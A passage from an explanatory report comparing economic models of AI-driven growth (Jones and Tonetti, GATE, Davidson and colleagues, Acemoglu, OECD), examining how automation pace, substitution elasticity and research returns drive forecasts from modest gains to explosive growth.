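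Jones and Tonetti also tested an automation rate half as high as ChatGPT reported. The lower bound on the machine advantage in private business then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In software the bound becomes negative, so people could have improved faster than machines. The March table leaves the entries for lost TFP growth blank in this test. With an advantage of 0.1 and a capital share of about 35%, the minimum loss from freezing automation would be only around 3% of TFP growth, compared with 87% in the main result. The January draft was less sensitive to the automation rate because it set σ at 0.5, and halving the rate still left a loss of at least 45%. Lowering σ to 0.3 made the historical conclusion more dependent on ChatGPT's estimates.

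The forecast is just as exposed. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut for calculating Φ from historical data:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

If σ is 0.3, human improvement is 0.5% and output growth is 3%, Φ reaches 1 when x is 1.75% a year. The measured x is 1.7%, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points determines whether American history implies steady or explosive growth, and a language model estimated x from the literature. At half the measured rate, the shortcut gives a Φ of 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3% a year, slower than today.

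The way the queries define a task could also bias x. Jones and Tonetti include only tasks that existed throughout the period, because in their model a new activity is just a new way of doing an old task. People now repair computers, which nobody did in 1950. If such jobs don't really correspond to older tasks, the human share has fallen more slowly than the list suggests. Weighting tasks equally is correct in the model, where tasks have a fixed definition, but a list that splits factory work into many small steps and treats management as a single item will show more automation than one that does the opposite. Repeated queries would show how much the lists differ, but correcting a bias that all of them share would take an independent source, such as researchers coding old industry manuals by hand.

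### Objections to using the past

Critics who expect faster growth mostly accept the equations but reject the history as a guide. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the January draft as a prime example of economists treating bottlenecks as serious constraints while AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects such robots around 2030 and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, whereas the slow simulation implies a date in the 2040s or later for the robots.

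Jones and Tonetti list work that humans may keep doing for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to exceed human productivity by about 2030 in any of these tasks that matter for growth, arguing that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining problems for robots are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. The evidence is METR's measurements of task length, other AI benchmarks and some demonstrations of dexterous robots. The METR measurements and the benchmarks cover work on a computer, so extending them to physical work is itself a forecast. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, noting that DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for them in 2005, more than 20 years ago.

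The critique is stronger on the data. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much paid work, so they cannot show a recent break in the automation rate. Bayesian Investor also points out that σ stops mattering once no essential task needs people. This holds in the model, where growth explodes at any σ below 1 when machines can do every task. If general-purpose robots arrived by 2030, even the computer sector's historical automation rate would be too slow, since at 4% a year people would still do more than a tenth of all tasks in 2035.

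## How much of the predicted growth comes from research rather than ordinary work?

AI can raise output through research, by finding ideas that make every worker and machine more productive, or through production, by doing jobs that people now do. Headline growth figures usually combine the two, although automating a laboratory may be very different from automating an office. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single process of automation speeds up both laboratories and ordinary firms, so their forecast doesn't attribute a separate share of growth to research. Other models treat the two channels separately.

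GATE holds TFP constant, so it includes just the production channel. Its research on chips and AI software only makes digital labour cheaper. At the starting rates of improvement that GATE assumes for both, a dollar spent on new chips buys about 2.2 times as much work after one year as it does at the start.

The model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes growth from both research and ordinary work. In their condition for growth without limit, automating production alone just reaches the threshold of 1, while automating general research alone reaches 0.53. The table applies their equations to an economy in which AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector and the number of people grows by 1% a year. Each source's contribution to long-run growth includes the effect of the ordinary capital that firms add because of it.

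| Source of output growth (points a year) | No tasks automated | 6% automated | 12% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| AI labour, from better software and chip designs | 0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| AI labour, from more chips | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| More people in production | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.6 | 14.1 |

General research supplies 35% of growth in every column. But most of the growth in AI labour comes from better software and chips, which are also products of research. If those count too, research accounts for 58% of growth when AI does 6% of tasks and 82% when it does 12%. Research's share therefore depends on whether a cheaper digital worker counts as ordinary labour or as a research result. It also depends on the returns to hardware research, which Davidson and colleagues set at 5. With the 1.8 implied by GATE, the 82% falls to 57%.

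### The case for ordinary work

The heads of several AI companies expect research to be AI's main contribution. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that a technology that automated all R&D and did nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, but they argue that the same technology would be worth more in ordinary jobs.

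Erdil and Barnett begin with American growth since 1988. Output per hour rose by about 1.9% a year, and TFP growth contributed 0.8 points of that. In official statistics, R&D funded by private firms accounts for 0.2 points. Public R&D is much smaller but spreads its benefits more widely, and Erdil and Barnett credit it with another 0.2. All R&D together then explains half of TFP growth and about 20% of the growth in output per hour. Capital accumulation explains about half of the growth in output per hour, and the rest comes from things like better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Spending is also higher on capital, at about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion on private R&D.

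The 20% is too low to compare with the growth models. New technology leads firms to add capital, and the models count the growth from that capital as part of the contribution of ideas. With labour's share of income at 0.6, this raises the contribution from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.67, or a third of the growth in output per hour. The historical accounts also cover decades when research effort grew by a few percent a year, and AI could make it grow much faster.

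Their comparison of elasticities is more relevant to future growth. A 1% rise in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1% rise in R&D. The country also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They conclude that anyone who wants to create the most value should automate the work on which the economy spends the most.

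Together, though, those two ratios imply that the first AI workers would add more output in research than in ordinary work. If R&D has a fifth of labour's effect on output but costs a twentieth as much, an extra dollar of research eventually adds about four times as much output as an extra dollar of ordinary labour. Firms underinvest in research because most of an invention's benefit goes to others. Research's advantage shrinks as it expands. If the elasticities stay constant, and ignoring the delay before research raises output, output is highest with one worker in research for every five elsewhere. Even with the R&D elasticity of 0.3 that Erdil and Barnett derive from Bloom and colleagues, the best ratio is one to two. Their main claim therefore still holds, since most AI workers would do ordinary work, but a far larger share than today would do research.

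They also expect research to be hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found much work that requires a physical presence or skilled, prolonged use of a computer. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most other jobs. Both classifications are guesses, one by two people and the other by a language model. The length of computer task that AI can complete has since grown quickly, so the argument is now stronger for wet laboratories than for software.

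### The reply about chips and AI software

AI research might be an exception, because it improves the AI that does it. Erdil and Barnett consider a runaway improvement in software unlikely if the stock of chips stays fixed. They note that, of the fields they studied, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in computing for experiments, each three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If ideas and experiments substitute for each other as poorly as labour and capital do in American manufacturing (σ = 0.7), Erdil and Barnett expect software to improve less than tenfold before the shortage of computing stops it. The bottleneck formula similarly implies that, if thinking makes up half of research costs, unlimited thinking raises research effort only fivefold.

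*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Erdil and Barnett leave out research on chips. Better chips provide more computing power for experiments, so hardware and software research together could keep accelerating where software research alone would stall. The weights of Davidson and colleagues support this objection, since the returns to hardware research are much higher than those to general research. But Erdil and Barnett had already argued that AI could speed up chip production only if firms used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably well beyond it, which would itself be broad automation.

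The reply also gives reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early:

- Their researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the first capable AI workers are expensive to run.
- Exceptional ability is worth more in research than in most jobs, and a few brilliant ideas can make up for many failed ones. A surgeon cannot work that way.
- Few regulations require a person to do the work.
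- The companies understand the job and have records of how their staff did it.

These reasons concern timing and do not raise research's share of the economy. The reply accepts that broad deployment may contribute more to growth, but argues that research on AI, chips and weapons matters more for national power. In the comments, one reader objects to Erdil and Barnett's observation that automated programming has not caused an explosion of scientific progress, arguing that coding tools had become good only recently and many organisations had barely adopted them.

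### Forecasts that count one round of savings

Most official forecasts contain no idea production function. They derive from a calculation by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that uses Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when a small part of the economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the cost saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 points a year. He starts from an estimate that AI could do or greatly speed up about 20% of American work, weighted by its value. A study of computer vision found that automation would be profitable in 23% of such cases, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. Two experiments with office workers found gains of 14% and 40%, which suggest an average labour saving of 27%. Because labour is only part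 of the cost, he puts the saving on the whole task at 14.4%, and 4.6% of 14.4% is 0.66%. He expects less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and change three of its inputs. They compare their result with Acemoglu's 2024 draft, in which he used a slightly higher labour share of costs and obtained about 0.7%.

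| Input | Acemoglu's draft | Aghion and Bunel | Their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Part of it where AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |

The central estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. Raising the share of tasks exposed to AI to 60% accounts for a factor of three, but this is the least well-supported change. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it counts tasks without weighting them by value. The higher share of exposed tasks where using AI is profitable assumes that computing gets 22% cheaper each year, which is more realistic than Acemoglu's assumption that costs stay constant. The higher cost saving comes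 from adding an experiment in which programmers finished a narrow coding task much faster.

Aghion and Bunel also look at earlier technologies. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 percentage points during America's computer boom around 2000. These figures include everything that changed in those years, including any research that the new technology made easier, so they do not isolate the gains from ordinary work.

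The most detailed version comes from economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimate savings in each industry, add the benefit to other industries that buy its products, and subtract an allowance for spending that shifts towards industries with slow productivity growth. Their 2026 update, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, covers 65 American industries and raises the top of the range from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year. It finds that the shift in spending reduces the gains only slightly, provided that consumers switch easily between industries' products or that workers and capital move freely.

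*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports a study of the euro area by Bergeaud and colleagues for the European Central Bank (ECB). The study applies Acemoglu's method to nearly 17,000 tasks and finds a TFP gain of 3.5% over ten years, or 2.9% after adjusting for how well prepared each country is. Euro-area TFP grew by about 0.5% a year in the previous decade, so even the smaller gain would be a large change.

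| Forecast | Area | Extra TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Euro area | 0.29–0.35 |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | United States | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Developed countries | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | United States | Up to 0.9 |

The OECD's other headline figures are higher because they measure labour productivity, which rises by more than total factor productivity as firms add capital. Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports that the OECD estimates AI will add 0.4 to 1.2 points a year to productivity growth across member countries, and that the International Monetary Fund estimates it will add up to half a point to world growth. The OECD's 2026 growth report varies the speed of adoption for seven high-income economies, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026).

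All of these forecasts estimate the gains from a single round of cost savings. The extra growth ends once firms have adopted AI wherever it is profitable, which is why Aghion and Bunel call the effect transitory. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) shows this fading most clearly because it covers 50 years. It uses Acemoglu's method, and according to Cunningham, its extra growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. The level of productivity is 1.5% higher by 2035 but only 3.7% higher by 2075.

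### What a research channel would add

These forecasts include scientists' jobs in their task lists, so they count the money that AI saves on research but not the additional discoveries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper, because the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* also suggests that making research more computer-intensive could by itself double productivity growth. Besiroglu and colleagues made a similar prediction, but it depended on their low β of 0.5.

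Leaving out AI's effect on research matters little if AI helps research only as much as it helps everything else. Suppose Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% gain also applied to research effort and built up evenly over ten years. With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and technology growing by 1.3% a year, the extra ideas would raise TFP by about 0.4% by the end of the decade, compared with 6.8% from ordinary production, and by about 2% eventually.

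With a larger boost to research, research would add more to growth than ordinary work. If AI doubled research effort at the start of the decade, TFP would be almost 10% higher after ten years, or about 0.9 points a year, more than Aghion and Bunel's whole forecast. In Benjamin Jones's laboratory model, machines that become ten times as productive and take over a quarter of the researchers' tasks would more than double research effort. None of the official forecasts includes anything of this kind, and Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound for this reason.

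The simulations predict that AI's help with ideas will permanently raise the growth rate. But with β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 3.1, a single improvement in research raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

A 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, includes gains from both ordinary work and research. In the forecast, AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and they do about 60% of the work, so output rises by 18% over ten years. Faster innovation also adds one percentage point to annual growth. Together with baseline growth of 1.5% a year, the two effects nearly double output over 20 years. Research contributes a little over a third of the gain from AI in the first ten years and slightly more than half over 20 years.

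The extra percentage point of growth is an assumption. According to the idea production function, keeping technology growing one point faster indefinitely would require research effort to jump by more than 75% at first and then grow by about 7% a year instead of 4%.

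## Which assumptions produce the differences between the forecasts?

The main forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to infinite income. The table compares their assumptions.

| Exercise | How AI enters research | σ | Returns to research | How automation proceeds | What limits growth | Headline prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel | It doesn't | Not used | Not used | One round of profitable adoption | Savings end after adoption | 0.07 and 0.68 extra points a year for ten years |
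| Besiroglu and colleagues | More computers per scientist | 1 | About 1.2 | One rise in the capital share of research | Population growth | Productivity growth 1.7 to 2 times as fast |
| Almeida and colleagues | Raises each researcher's output | Not used | General 0.26, AI 2 | No automation share | Population growth | Technology grows 1.6% a year |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Adds researchers | Not used | 0.31 | Effort rises fivefold a year for ten years | Ideas get harder to find | TFP rises about 50-fold in ten years |
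| GATE | It doesn't | 0.61 | Chips 1.8, software 0.44, per dollar | Depends on the training compute a planner buys | Human tasks, chip prices, efficiency ceilings | World output grows 23% in 2027 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does a share of tasks in three research sectors | 1 | General 0.32, chips 5, software 1 | Overnight jump | Nothing, above the threshold | Infinite output 6 to 16 years after the jump |
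| Benjamin Jones | Does tasks in a laboratory | 0.5 | Not used | One chosen jump | Human tasks | Tenfold faster research only if AI takes about half of human tasks |
| Tadepalli | Does tasks in AI research | 0.61 | Efficiency 1.07, capability 3.45 | Inferred from test-task lengths | The lower of the two returns | Unlimited acceleration in 49% of draws |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | Same share as in production | 0.3 | 0.33 | Machines improve at their historical pace | Human tasks | Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 |
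| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Same share as in production | 0.3 | 0.33 | Machines improve as in the computer industry | Nothing, unless some tasks stay human | Infinite income around 2060 |

The returns to general research explain almost none of the disagreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse set them at 0.31, Davidson and colleagues at 0.32, and Jones and Tonetti at 0.33. If research effort in Jones and Tonetti's model grew fivefold each year, the stock of ideas would eventually grow at a continuous rate of 54% a year, compared with 50% in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation. If effort grew by only 3% a year, as it does at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulation, both equations would give about 1%. The predictions differ because research effort grows at different speeds, which depend mostly on σ and on how automation proceeds.

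### Substitution between tasks

If a third of all tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, the total would rise by a factor of 1.19 with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, by a factor of 1.87 with GATE's default of 0.61, and without limit with the σ of 1 that Davidson and colleagues use.

The two finite figures can be compared only after a conversion. GATE's total covers only labour tasks, and labour has an exponent of 0.65 in its output equation, so output first rises to 1.5 times its original level and reaches 1.87 times only when ordinary capital has grown in proportion. Jones and Tonetti include machine work in their tasks, so their 1.19 already refers to output.

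GATE also expresses σ through ρ, which it sets to −0.65 by default. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of −2.33, which is within the range of −5 to −0.2 that users may choose, according to the *GATE* paper. That range corresponds to a σ between 0.17 and 0.83. Across it, infinite productivity on a third of labour tasks multiplies the labour total by between 1.08 and 7.6.

The effect is larger in the simulations by Davidson and colleagues, where AI's share of tasks stays fixed after the overnight jump. If σ is below 1, the remaining human tasks cap both production and research. With 20% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, labour input and research effort can rise by a factor of at most 1.76, even with unlimited AI. General technology ends up about 20% higher and the economy adds capital to match, so output eventually reaches about 2.4 times what it would be without AI. The same calculation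 for each of their shocks gives the following results.

| Overnight shock | σ = 1 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does 20% of tasks in every sector | Singularity after about 9 years | Output at most 2.4 times as high | 1.6 times |
| AI does 15% of tasks in every sector | Singularity after about 16 years | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks | Singularity after about 6 years | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

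In the last case, software would still improve very quickly, because people no longer do any software research. The rest of the economy would gain little from this while people still did 95% of the other tasks.

Setting σ to 1 is partly a choice of mathematical form. It gives Davidson and colleagues a condition that fits on one line, and they discuss lower values separately. The difference between 0.3 and 0.61 comes from how the evidence is used. Both values are based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, but only Jones and Tonetti adjust those estimates downwards to describe substitution between tasks.

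Changing σ alone also exaggerates its importance in a model fitted to past growth. That is why Jones and Tonetti's forecasts for 2040 and 2060 hardly changed when they lowered σ between drafts.

### The pace of automation

In both GATE and Jones and Tonetti's model, effective labour grows by x / (1 − σ) a year if machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year. The value of 1 / (1 − σ) is 2.54 in GATE and 1.43 in Jones and Tonetti's model, but x differs much more. It averaged 1.7% a year in the American private business sector. In GATE, AI takes over 7 to 8 of every 100 tasks a year if training compute roughly triples annually, which is about 10.7% of the remaining tasks when 30% are already automated.

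| Tasks automated each year (x) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, private business | 2.4% growth | 4.3% |
| 4%, computer industry | 5.7% | 10% |
| 10.7%, GATE with 30% automated | 15% | 27% |

These growth rates assume that capital keeps up with output and, in GATE's case, that there are enough digital workers. With Jones and Tonetti's inputs, GATE's rule gives 2.4% a year, close to the 2.3% by which labour-augmenting productivity grew in the United States. With GATE's inputs, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 27%. The pace of automation accounts for a factor of about six in the difference between those two rates, and σ for a factor of less than two. Among models that set σ below 1, the pace of automation is therefore the assumption that affects the forecast most.

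Jones and Tonetti's two simulations use the same σ, returns to research, investment rate and population growth. They differ mainly in how fast machines improve, yet one reaches 2.5% growth by 2075 and the other reaches infinite income around 2060.

These two cases differ in how the scenario is defined. Jones and Tonetti describe one as continuing the past and the other as breaking with it, and regard them as two extremes. Data from 1950 to 2023 are enough to measure x for each case, but not to determine which case AI will resemble.

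The forecasts also differ partly because GATE and Jones and Tonetti use different mathematical forms for the approach to full automation. In GATE, the automated share of tasks rises linearly as training compute grows exponentially. At 7.5 percentage points a year, AI goes from doing 30% of tasks to all of them in a little over nine years. Meanwhile x, the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, rises from 10.7% to 15% when half of all tasks are automated and 75% when nine tenths are. If x stayed at 10.7%, people would still do about 26% of tasks after those nine years, and growth would stay near 27% a year. The linear path therefore makes growth accelerate even without feedback from richer economies to more AI.

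### Three meanings of "automated"

An automation share of 30% or 13% means something different in each paper. Potlogea and Ho define GATE's share as the proportion of tasks that AI can do, whether or not it does them all. Jones and Tonetti count the tasks that machines actually do, including those tractors and lathes took over long ago. Davidson and colleagues measure the share of labour costs that firms would pay to AI.

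This explains why GATE starts in 2025 with 10% of tasks automated, while Jones and Tonetti put the share at 81% in 2023. If AI raised GATE's share from 10% to 30%, it would automate 22% of the tasks still done by humans. In Jones and Tonetti's units, the same change would reduce the human share from 19% to about 15%, which would take around 15 years at the historical rate.

Converting to labour costs makes a larger difference. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines took over 72% of the tasks people did in 1950 by 2023. But capital's share of income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023, so only about 11% of labour's 1950 share of income moved to capital, all of it after 2000. Spending on each automated task shrank as the task got cheaper, which offset the growth in the number of automated tasks.

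The 13% threshold of Davidson and colleagues is therefore a much bigger step than automating 13% of tasks. At the historical pace, machines take over 13% of the remaining human tasks in about eight years, but they have never taken over 13% of the wage bill that quickly. The two measures are the same when σ is 1, so the distinction disappears from the model.

The six years to the software singularity are counted from an overnight jump in automation, so they also leave out the time needed to reach that level. On GATE's straight line, automation takes about 12 years to rise from 10% to 100% if training compute triples annually. If software research followed the computer industry's historical automation rate of 4% a year, automating 90% of it would take 58 years. Partial automation would speed up research along the way, so these periods cannot simply be added to the six years.

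Forecasts that count one round of savings are based on much less automation. Acemoglu estimates that AI will profitably affect 4.6% of the economy and save 27% of the labour on the affected tasks, or about 1.2% of all labour. Under the long-run formula of Davidson and colleagues, growth would rise from 1.5% to about 1.7% a year if AI did 1.2% of the tasks in every sector, and to 2.2% if it did the full 4.6%.

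Acemoglu forecasts an extra 0.07 percentage points of annual growth for ten years. The smaller of the two gains above is about twice as large and is permanent because it includes research, though it takes decades to build up. Both approaches therefore predict modest effects when AI automates this little work. Most of the difference between Acemoglu's forecast and explosive growth comes from how much work AI is assumed to take over, and the research feedback then magnifies that difference.

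### Returns per researcher and per dollar

Davidson and colleagues use 5 for the returns to hardware research, and GATE's exponents imply 1.8. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the return to research effort measured in researchers and the second is the return to money.

The gap arises because GATE multiplies its returns by 0.35 to account for spending that only raises the price of research. Without this factor, GATE's 1.8 would be 5.2, and its software return of 0.44 would be 1.25. Davidson and colleagues use 5 and 1 in the same units.

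| Returns used in the explosion condition | Hardware | Software | Share of tasks needed in every sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, per researcher | 5 | 1 | 13% |
| GATE, converted to researchers | 5.2 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| GATE, per dollar | 1.8 | 0.44 | 26% |

After the conversion, the two models agree almost exactly. Their thresholds differ only if one applies GATE's returns per dollar to AI researchers.

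The appropriate unit depends on who does the research. A company that doubles its budget for human researchers has to compete for a limited number of people, so it pays each of them more. AI researchers get cheaper as chips and software improve, so their price does not rise in the same way. The *GATE* paper explains that lowering λ is a way to represent research that depends on people. Since AI does no research in GATE, the paper's lower figure suits its scenario, and the higher one suits a scenario in which AI replaces researchers. Both figures still depend on evidence, because the 5 and the 5.2 come from estimates that could be wrong together.

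Jones and Tonetti measure research in a third unit, the amount of output spent on it. But they take their β of 3 from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort by dividing spending by the earnings of skilled workers. If effort measured this way grows by 4% a year and skilled pay by 2%, spending grows by 6%. TFP growth of 1.3% then implies a return of about 0.22 for each unit of output, instead of 0.32 for each researcher.

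With the other parameters unchanged, this conversion would lower the feedback index Φ in the private-business case from 0.95 to about 0.62, and long-run growth from 19% a year to about 1.6%. In the computer case, Φ would fall from 2.06 to about 1.3, and growth would still explode. The conversion is approximate because it depends on how fast pay rises and on how Jones and Tonetti scale their stock of ideas, but it shows that a number copied correctly from one paper can mean something different in another.

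### Starting growth rates

Starting growth rates affect only when an explosion happens. GATE begins with software improving by 70% a year and hardware by 27.5%, compared with 110% and 37% in the simulations by Davidson and colleagues. Using GATE's rates as continuous rates, the two-equation version of the software shock reaches its singularity after about ten years instead of seven.

This disagreement is about evidence, mainly on how fast AI software has recently improved, and it is small compared with the others. Changing only this part of the shock would move the date by three years, while replacing a σ of 1 with 0.61 would remove the singularity altogether.

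### Who decides how much to spend

In GATE, a planner chooses spending, while Jones and Tonetti, like Davidson and colleagues, fix it as a share of output. One way to see how much the planner matters is to keep GATE's link between computing and tasks but let the largest training run grow at a constant rate. Automation then starts to rise once the largest run uses about 230 times as much effective compute as the largest one at the start of 2025.

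| Growth in effective training compute | AI starts taking over more tasks | 30% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | Around the start of 2030 | Late 2032 | 2042 |
| 10-fold a year | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 | 2033 |

In the default simulation, where a planner chooses the spending, Potlogea and Ho's model economy grows by 23% in 2027. If training compute instead grew threefold a year, AI would not reach the same share of automation until about five years later. With tenfold growth, the delay would be only a year or two. The same automation curve therefore gives very different dates depending on whether a planner or a trend determines the spending, and the choice of trend matters too.

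The date also depends on the planner's preferences, including η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The *GATE* paper cites a survey whose American average implies an η of about 1.7, but chooses a default of 1.45 on the grounds that people in richer countries are more willing to postpone consumption. Users can set η anywhere from 1 to 6. If consumption per person grows by 20% a year, the planner requires an annual return of 25% when η is 1, 34% at the default and 65% when η is 3. A higher η therefore reduces investment when growth speeds up.

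In Jones and Tonetti's baseline case with private-business history, doubling investment in capital from 20% to 40% of output would raise income by about half if the stock of ideas stayed the same. But research receives a fixed share of output, so the richer economy would also find more ideas and eventually gain much more. The long-run growth rate would not change. The investment rate does not appear in their index Φ or in the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive. The investment rate affects how rich the economy is at a given date, so it matters most in forecasts for particular years.

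These differences come from what each exercise is meant to describe. The *GATE* paper presents the planner as a benchmark for an economy with few frictions. Historical spending rules describe how an economy has behaved but leave out the possibility that investors would spend far more if they saw AI taking over work.

### Ceilings on chips and software

GATE's 10,000-fold limit on software slows progress gradually as software approaches it. With this slowdown added to the two-equation version of the software shock, growth in output from extra computing starts at about 4% a year, peaks at about 6.5% after three years and then declines. Without the limit, growth passes 30% after about five years and continues to infinity.

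A ceiling 100 times as high would delay the slowdown and allow a higher peak. The ceiling's value is a matter of evidence, but whether a model needs one depends on the question it is used to answer. A ceiling is not needed to find the condition for explosive growth, but it is needed to forecast output in a given year, because even a distant ceiling keeps calculated output from reaching infinity.

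## Are the inputs to these models measured well enough?

The models disagree most about how fast AI will take over tasks, which nobody can measure yet. But two inputs to the research feedback, the returns to software research (r) and the share of that research that is automated (f), describe the present. Researchers have published many estimates of r, most between 0.4 and 4, and AI companies have begun to publish figures that resemble f.

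### Chess engines

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set the returns to software research at 1. The estimate based on the most data is a little lower and comes from Stockfish, the open-source chess program on which GATE's λ is based. Erdil and colleagues followed its progress from 2013 to 2024 and converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency. They counted 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the computer's speed raises the program's rating by about that much. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's shared testing platform.

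They fitted the idea production function to 255 measurements, allowing for random noise and sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when the program began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The best fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, so r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% range runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so self-improvement could either fade or accelerate. The range also includes 0.67, the value that r must exceed for the software shock of Davidson and colleagues to end in a singularity.

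Developers may run more tests when they expect improvements to come easily, and the fit would then credit the tests with progress that would have happened anyway. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. The estimate of 0.83 is also hard to apply to AI because tests are experiments, so it describes the effect of running more experiments, while a laboratory that automates its researchers needs to know the effect of additional thinking.

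For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field, so they combined it with a broad starting assumption centred on r = 1. Their central estimates of r are 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The 90% range for linear programming runs from 0.25 to 3.1.

Even the economy-wide r of 0.32 has little statistical support. The models nearly agree on it largely because they take it from the same study. American TFP and research effort rose together so steadily that 67 years of data give about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on TFP.

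### AI laboratories

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for AI itself in two ways. One used the number of published papers as the measure of research effort and, according to Tadepalli, gave central estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. But paper counts miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which came from work on vision.

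Their other measure uses the staff and computing of OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85, and computing received about two thirds of the money. These figures give

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The estimates of r above 1 come from papers, while the laboratory's own inputs give a value just below 1. Ho and Whitfill write that if computing for experiments were fixed and σ were 1, the effective r would fall to a third of these values, or about 0.6 for language models and 0.3 on the laboratory data.

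The laboratory calculation also leaves out academic research that companies use for free. Academic effort probably grows more slowly, so including it would raise r. The speed of software progress is a larger source of uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, collects estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table converts them into returns by assuming, as that paper does, that research effort triples each year. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

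| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small runs | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, runs of frontier size | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Dividing one growth rate by another gives the right r only when both have been steady for a long time. When Erdil and colleagues tried this shortcut on Stockfish, a volunteer chess project, they got 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from the full data. AI laboratories have grown far less steadily than Stockfish, so the shortcut's error could be at least as large for them.

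### Forethought's simulations

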